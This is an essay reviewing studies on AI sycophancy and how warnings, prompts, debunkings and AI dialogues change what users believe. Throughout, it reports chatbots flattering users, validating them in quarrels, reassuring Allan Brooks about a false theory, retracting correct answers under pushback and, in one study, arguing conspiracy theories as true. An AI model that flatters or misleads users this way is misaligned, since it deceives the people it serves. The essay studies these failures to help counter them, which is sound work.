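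A more basic limitation is that most of the tasks had no answer that participants wanted. They had no reason to hope that a particular share of South Americans live in Brazil, and the LSAT students wanted whichever answer would earn them money. These studies therefore tested explanations under favourable conditions, because participants had no motive to avoid finding the flaw. Someone who hopes that a chatbot is right about his talent has such a motive, and often can't check its reasons either. Allan Brooks, for example, could not judge the code that ChatGPT cited as proof.

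## Do warnings and prompts that raise doubt change what users conclude?

Few readers look for a flaw in an explanation unless something makes them doubt it. A warning that a chatbot may flatter people gives them a reason to doubt the chatbot, while a question such as "What would show that you are wrong?" prompts them to doubt their own conclusion. People can doubt the chatbot without doubting the conclusion. For example, a man who learns that his chatbot flatters people may still think it was right about his quarrel.

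### Three banners on a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who had been through a real conflict, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed the conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

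One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The plainest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest banner also warned that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise or otherwise make amends.

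The table gives each banner's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. A negative value means that people who saw the banner gave lower ratings on average than people who saw none.

| Rating | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
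| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| User's sense of being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| User's willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.18 means that about 57% of people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who read the flattery warning. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. None of the changes in the last two rows was significant. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI, which is what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, had no detectable effect on any of the measures.

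The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the flattery warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but the margins of error for people's sense of being right extend to about −0.2 for both warnings. If we assume, for illustration, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the flattery warning would have lowered people's sense of being right by about 0.12 points, and by 0.29 at most. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the gap between flattered and criticised people was 1.04 points.

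Everyone in the banner experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed. Measuring that would require a comparison group that talked to an impartial chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, an earlier paper by Ibrahim and others, included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

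### Why people might trust a chatbot less and still agree with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. One is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The banners did not change how understood people felt. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery still affected people's behaviour after they recognised it as insincere.

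Another possible reason is that people think the warning applies to somebody else, because they accept that flattery sways users in general but doubt that it sways them personally. A user who has just described a quarrel in detail may also feel that the chatbot sided with her because of those details.

Finally, a warning may make users feel that they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more. The evidence Ibrahim and colleagues cite for this includes a lesson for Estonian pupils by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru. The lesson is weak evidence, because it made pupils follow ChatGPT's correct advice less often and its wrong advice no more often.

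Other researchers have also found that people's trust can fall without a matching change in what they conclude. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju, in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in political discussions. If so, the problem extends beyond quarrels in which people's opinion of themselves is at stake. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, preparing readers in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article.

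Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculating people against misinformation steered them away from dubious news sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study of 77 people whose AI system sometimes gave them plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much had a habit of hesitating over a falsehood and then accepting it.

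### Lessons about flattery and error

A lesson can explain more than a warning banner. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 pupils in their final year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Before starting, 19 pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

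Pupils who had read the full text adopted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% among those who had read only the introduction. This difference of about 7 points has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the full-text group also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and that difference was significant. The lesson therefore seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better judges. Those who had read the full text followed right advice only about 14 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 25 points for those who had read only the introduction.

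Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people how to deal with chatbot flattery. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. After two of these tasks, everyone watched a video that mentioned flattery. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. Everyone then did two more tasks.

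Neither lesson significantly improved the final rankings. People's initial rankings included an average of 2.21 items that experts would have left out, and people who made more of these mistakes also got more of them back in GPT-4o's advice. The lesson on flattery did not significantly reduce this. It did make GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, cutting the odds by about three quarters relative to the change in the other group. But before the lesson, the advice this group received had matched their own rankings unusually closely, so some of the drop may be a return to normal.

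A longer lesson has done better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested such a lesson with middle-school pupils doing science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of the 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop that covered how chatbots work, why they fail, and practices such as asking follow-up questions. Those pupils asked follow-up questions more often than the others (59% against 28%) and judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, though the gains were modest.

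### Tasks in which a warning helped

Warnings seem to work better when people can see the right answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. A sample with more dark cells than light ones, for example, meant the patient was ill. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and consistently made the same kind of mistake. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

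In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, emphasising that the system was wrong 20% of the time protected people from its bad advice and bias better than emphasising that it was correct 80% of the time. In another experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people picked up, but people who had the AI's help and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

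In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Participants sorted geometric shapes into types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-made, and the advice they received became much less accurate partway through. In a summary from TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, Peters says the sceptical instruction hardly affected how people used the advice.

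The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Anyone can see whether a picture has more dark cells than light ones, so people who doubt the AI can look again and correct it. The rules for sorting shapes were hard enough that a few people in a trial run never worked them out. Doubting the advice doesn't help much when people have no better answer. Most users whose AI sides with them in a quarrel are in a similar position, because they can't easily check what the other person was thinking.

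### Asking what would show you are wrong

In a 1984 paper, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways to make people judge evidence more fairly. They gave students who supported or opposed capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Students given no further instructions tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing. Telling others to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

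In a second experiment, students chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a particular personality. They tested the idea more fairly when the materials brought the opposite personality to mind, and again an instruction to be fair did less. The instruction probably fails because people think they are already being fair, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task and brings up evidence they would not otherwise have thought of.

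None of the experiments with flattering chatbots described here asked users to doubt the chatbot's answers. The closest is a study by Braden Hall and William Hart, described in a Korean article, Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an unmodified popular model. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and worked out their thoughts more fully. But people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, and the unmodified model had much the same effect as the validating one. People who most need a challenge may therefore be unlikely to choose it.

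What a person knows also limits how useful the question is. The students had both studies in front of them. Allan Brooks could not judge ChatGPT's code, but he could have worked out what to expect if his theory were false, such as that no expert would take it up and that he could not break any real encryption.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also build software that makes people think before they accept advice, an approach researchers call "cognitive forcing". In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least. The benefits were also greater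 for people who enjoy hard thinking.

Newer evidence suggests that slowing down makes people follow AI less, whether the AI is right or wrong. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations adopted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), and pupils who took longer over correct ones also rejected more of them (0.35). These correlations don't show that slowing down was the cause, because pupils who meant to solve the puzzles themselves would have taken longer anyway. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes an interface that makes writers reflect on AI suggestions, citing evidence that people rely less on AI when a task is more demanding.

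Deciding first has a drawback when the adviser is a chatbot, because a chatbot that learns the user's decision can repeat it. Koyuturk's participants all ranked the items before they talked to GPT-4o, and their mistakes turned up again in its advice, though some may have been mistakes that people and GPT-4o were both likely to make. It is safer to write the decision down and ask the chatbot about the problem without revealing what was decided.

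Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people continued to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked the answers, while others never did.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

Doubting a conclusion sometimes means admitting you don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing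 for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | – | 6% | – |
| 1b | 44% | – | 3% | – |
| 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Without payment, people who could use the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who couldn't. The AI users also answered more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. Their average confidence in experiment 2 was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without AI.

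Payment restored only some of the lost caution. In experiments 3 and 4, it raised the share of "I don't know" answers among AI users by 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the drop the AI had caused. In experiment 2, where people read about the payment only once, it had no significant effect on that share. But paid participants asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right when they had access to it.

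Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and given how much they trusted the AI, it was reasonable to answer. Paid AI users in experiment 2 had an average confidence of 73.5. If that is read as a probability, they could expect to gain 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10, or about 4.7 cents per answer, which is better than saying "I don't know". In fact they lost about 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for paid participants without AI. Their mistake was to trust the AI too much, but some of the best-known models got most of these questions right, so people used to those models had some grounds for trusting the advice.

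Having to click for advice, a form of cognitive forcing, seems to have done little to make people admit that they didn't know. In experiment 3 people saw the advice only if they asked for it, as in one of the 2021 designs, while in experiment 4 it appeared automatically. The share of "I don't know" answers was almost the same in both, though the comparison is rough because these were separate experiments.

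### Prompts aimed at the chatbot

A user can also try to get a less flattering answer in the first place. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether the phrasing of a prompt affects how flattering the reply is. They wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded each one as statements making the same claim. They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for flattery.

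Replies to questions contained almost no flattery, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for it. The models also flattered users more when they sounded more certain, with the least flattery for plain statements, more for "I believe that", and the most for "I am convinced that". Claims in the first person drew more flattery than claims about what "the user" believed.

Some of the gap between questions and statements may come from how the researchers measured it, since a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Their next test avoids this problem by starting with statements that already give the user's opinion. A model turned each statement into a question before answering it, which reduced flattery much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. This worked best when a separate model did the rewording, so the model that answered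 saw only the question.

AISI's summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying "I believe X". Brooks got his first useful estimate from Gemini after he put his question neutrally in a new chat. But the institute tested single messages written by its researchers, on topics with no clear factual answer, and did not test whether less flattering replies change people's minds. Telling a chatbot not to flatter may work better than this experiment suggests. Lee's Korean article reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%.

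Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a weak check because its answer may depend on how the user seems to feel. Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks dozens of times, and it kept reassuring him. A user who sounds doubtful may instead get a chatbot to retract a correct answer. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about climate change from 15 AI models. All 15 retracted a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. When Illingworth tried something similar on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one gave way.

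Slow AI's *Your AI Agrees With You, Even When You're Wrong* cites a test in which pressure from the user moved models from a wrong answer to a right one more often (44%) than from a right answer to a wrong one (15%). Even so, a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction or a new mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that when a user doubts its answers, it changes 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it will change 24 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so two out of three answers it changes were right to begin with. Of the 64 answers it keeps, 56 are right, or about 88%, only a little better than the original 80%.

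Asking a different system a neutral question, without mentioning the first answer, is a better check because the second system has no earlier answer to repeat or reverse. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Two systems can also make the same mistake.

### Which explanation fits

The banner experiment counts against the view that users reason soundly but trust the chatbot too much. The flattery warning told them that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Knowing this made Chandra and colleagues' simulated user much harder to mislead, but real users trusted the chatbot only a little less and hardly changed their conclusions. They may already have been sure they were right, so that ignoring the flattery just returned them to their original view. Researchers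 could test this by asking people how far they were in the right before the chat as well as after it.

The film questions fit that view better, because people's answers were mostly reasonable given how much they trusted the AI. They had no reason to hope that a turtle was a particular colour, so wishful thinking can't explain why they accepted the AI's advice.

The simplest account of why trust fell but conclusions didn't change is that people's explanations outlast the evidence for them. By the end of a flattering chat, the user has several reasons to think she behaved well, and a warning about the chatbot doesn't refute any of them. Cheng and colleagues also found that the replies rarely mention the other person's point of view, which a warning doesn't supply. Asking people to consider the opposite makes them look for what is missing, which may be why it worked when an appeal to fairness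 did not.

Wishful thinking explains that result just as well. The students had strong opinions on capital punishment, so the 1984 experiment can't separate the two accounts. Both predict that warnings work best before people have heard the reasons. The banners were on screen from the first message but had little effect, so showing a warning early does not seem to be enough if it gives people no reason to think the other side might be right.

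## Do detailed corrections and conversations undo the belief?

A correction can show a user that her reasons for a conclusion are wrong, which a warning about flattery cannot do. Researchers have tested corrections ranging from a single paragraph to a conversation with an AI system.

### A misleading article about tax cuts

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Emily Spearing, who also led the hit-and-run experiments, and her colleagues had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Most people have heard of this idea but don't hold a firm view on it. After reading the article, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, including one that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of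 society. They also rated their trust in AI-generated information. A control group read about a retiring radio host instead.

In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, some people then saw the notice that ChatGPT shows its users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others had first read an inoculation, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes make things up. The inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information, but neither text significantly reduced agreement with the seven statements. Whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author also made no significant difference.

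The second experiment, with 620 Americans, used a new article whose arguments rested on invented experts, statistics and studies. One group first read a longer inoculation that described this kind of invention. Another group read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and that critics think the policy mainly benefits the wealthy, creates few jobs and does little for growth. A further group read both. The table gives the share of the article's effect that each remedy removed, calculated from the paper's test statistics assuming equal group sizes.

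| Remedy | Experiment | Share of effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article | 1 | 10% |
| Inoculation before the article | 1 | 11% |
| Inoculation before the article | 2 | 30% |
| Debunking after the article | 2 | 43% |
| Inoculation before, debunking after | 2 | 76% |

Only the debunking and the combination had significant effects. Spearing and her colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because that group no longer differed significantly from the control group. But an estimated quarter of the effect remained, about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.27 either way, so the article may have kept anywhere from none to more than half of its original influence.

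The result also doesn't show that inoculation and debunking strengthen each other. Their separate effects add up to 73%, almost the same as the combination's 76%. Some of the fall in agreement may also be due to arguments against trickle-down economics in the debunking, which the control group never read. If so, the invented evidence kept more influence than the table suggests.

The disclaimer and the inoculation probably did little because readers still had to work out which arguments were bad, and few knew enough economics to do that. People may also have assumed that they would notice any falsehood. Readers of the debunking were told that this particular article was misleading and were given another way to think about the policy. However, the participants only read a text, and nobody has run the same comparison on people who developed the idea in conversation with a chatbot.

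### Attacking the source after the claim

Discrediting a source can work better than the inoculation did. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 Americans five invented news stories. In one, a researcher says a blood-pressure drug relieves menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then says the claim is false, reveals that the researcher hid funding from the drug's manufacturer, or does both. Exposing the funding made people rely less on the claim, saying the claim was false reduced their reliance more, and doing both reduced it most.

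The attack on the researcher was about one person and one claim, while Spearing's inoculation was about AI in general. The stories also included an instruction to disregard the claim, so even the version that only exposed the funding was partly a retraction.

The kind of accusation seems to matter too. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which revealing a scientist's conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as refuting them did, while calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is closer to an accusation of sloppiness. The flattery banners were closer to an accusation of bias but still had little effect. A more specific accusation might work better, such as showing a user that the same chatbot sided with the other person when given that person's account.

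### What a good debunking contains

The usual way to debunk a claim, sometimes called a truth sandwich, is to state the truth, warn that a false claim is coming, explain why the claim is wrong and why it seemed right, and then state the truth again.

Suppose a man notices that the formula n² + n + 41 keeps producing prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A chatbot tries every value of n from 0 to 19, gets a prime each time and congratulates him on discovering a formula that never fails. A friend could reply:

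> The chatbot was wrong that n² + n + 41 always gives a prime. When n is 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim looked true because the formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39, and the chatbot stopped at 19. You noticed something real, but mathematicians have known about this run of forty primes since the 18th century, and they have proved that no formula of this kind gives only primes.

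He can check the case of 40 on a calculator, so he doesn't have to take his friend's word for it. He needs her explanation of the twenty successes, which would otherwise still look like evidence, just as the readers of the warehouse reports needed another cause for the fire. If she had said only that chatbots make things up, he could have replied that he had seen the primes himself.

Her remark that he noticed something real is meant to address the wish behind the belief. If he can keep some credit, he has less reason to look for a gap in the correction. This is a plausible inference from the wishful-thinking view, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

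### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that people give up cherished beliefs comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with an AI system instructed to change their minds. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was largely unchanged two months later. People who chatted with the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

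The AI might have succeeded because it gave good evidence, or because it seemed neutral, was patient and polite, or wore people down with long replies. To find out, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers rated their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to GPT-4.

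| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did significantly worse. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half the original effect, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. The instruction for the version without evidence excluded facts, sources and logical argument all at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

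The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether a full conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message responding to the person's own reasons, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, though the figure could be as low as 58%.

A list of facts that ignores a person's own reasons seems to lower belief much less than a conversation does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, while a list of known facts lowered it by about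 1 point more. The effect was smaller than for older theories, perhaps because there was less evidence to cite. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI more often urged people not to draw conclusions yet.

These results fit poorly with the idea that people protect conspiracy theories from evidence because they want them to be true. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among the others, but the difference was not significant. Kunda's version of motivated reasoning fits the results better, since she thought that people give up a belief when they run out of reasons for it.

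Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, but less firmly. After the full conversation with GPT-5.2, the average rating was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who had leaned towards "true", 23% ended up leaning towards "false", compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. A theory about the Kennedy assassination isn't about the believer's own talents or conduct, so it may be easier to give up than a chatbot's praise.

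### When a chatbot produced the belief

Most participants in those experiments had probably picked up their theories from other people. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an AI system created the belief and another conversation with the AI corrected it. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it at 55 out of 100 on average. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued to some of them that the theory was true, and their belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and a second instance of the model rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards gave similar results.

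A chatbot can therefore correct beliefs that came from a chatbot, at least under favourable conditions. Here, the beliefs were a few minutes old, and the people responsible for the deception admitted to it. The researchers also asked only how likely the theory was to be true, which would not reveal a continued-influence effect.

People also liked the misleading AI better. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for an AI that argued against the theory, and found it more informative and less adversarial. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already found half-believable. Given the choice, many users would presumably go back to the chatbot that misled them.

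In a fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. The image labels had no significant effect on sharing. Unlike a label, which mainly gives people a reason for doubt, a detailed correction gives them something to say. But these participants started out unsure, and committed partisans may post for reasons that a correction doesn't address.

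A chatbot can also correct its own mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either a web page, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or Drew itself corrected the claim. The three corrections did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs, though with 40 people per group a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. People corrected by Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other groups.

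Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct themselves so that users keep trusting them, but whether that trust is good for users depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Drew was following a script written by people who knew the right answer, whereas ChatGPT had no such script when Allan Brooks asked it for reality checks. In the chat logs analysed in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones more strongly and for longer than the user's messages did. A user who wants a correction is therefore better off starting a new conversation.

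### Better with the AI, worse without it

Correcting one false belief doesn't necessarily teach a person to recognise the next one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the headlines with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged four new items on their own.

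Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, or about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four per person. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

The experiment gives good evidence that the conversations did not teach people to spot fakes, but it can't show that they made people worse. No group judged news for a month without AI, so boredom, tiredness or harder items could have caused some of the drop. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. People's accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a margin of error of about 8.5, which is compatible with either no change or a considerable loss.

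The researchers had also removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so the advice participants received was unusually reliable. Outside the laboratory, people who rely on a chatbot to check claims would also accept its mistakes.

The way the chatbot helps may matter. In the transcripts, people whose conversations contained guiding questions tended to do worse while they had the chatbot and better afterwards on their own. However, the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and assigned none of them at random, so some of these associations are probably due to chance.

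### A second AI system, a human expert or a test

In all these experiments, somebody had already decided which side the AI corrector should argue, an advantage that ordinary users lack. The experiments show that AI systems can persuade people of the truth when instructed to, but not that a user who consults a second system will be told the truth.

Different systems often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of AI models judge the same claims. If each model accepts a false claim with probability $p$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is:

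$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With these correlations, both would accept 4.2% of false claims if they were from the same family and 3.3% if they were from different families. Choosing a model from another company would therefore help a little, but much less than a user might expect.

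Asking many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

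These shared mistakes mostly come from what the models have learned, whereas flattery comes largely from the conversation. A second system that sees only a neutral question is therefore a better check on praise than on a widespread factual error.

A human expert is less likely to share a chatbot's particular mistakes and can ask about things the user left out. But the experiments described here varied only whom participants thought they were talking to, and none compared a real expert with an AI system. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that GPT-4o was an expert and others that it was an AI, and found no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19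 fell by about 13 points when people thought they were talking to a person and 7 points when they knew it was an AI. Participants saw the supposed person as more neutral.

The studies differ in topic and date, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of AI, particularly on health. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have affected the comparison. If the result holds, a person with the same facts might correct some beliefs better than an AI system does. But it is harder to find someone with the facts and the time. Brooks's messages to researchers, for example, went unanswered.

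Testing a claim directly doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. The man with the prime formula can try 40, a user who thinks he can break encryption can try to decrypt a message someone else encrypted, and a user whose chatbot sided with her in a quarrel can ask the other person what happened. No participants in the experiments described here were asked to test a chatbot's claim this way, so the evidence comes from individual cases and is mixed. Micky Small's belief survived one failed meeting but collapsed after the next.

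A failed test is easy to explain away if nobody said beforehand what failure would mean. It should help to write down the expected result, the date, and what to conclude if the result doesn't happen, before asking the chatbot anything more. A friend can then point to the written prediction if the chatbot offers a reason why the test didn't count.
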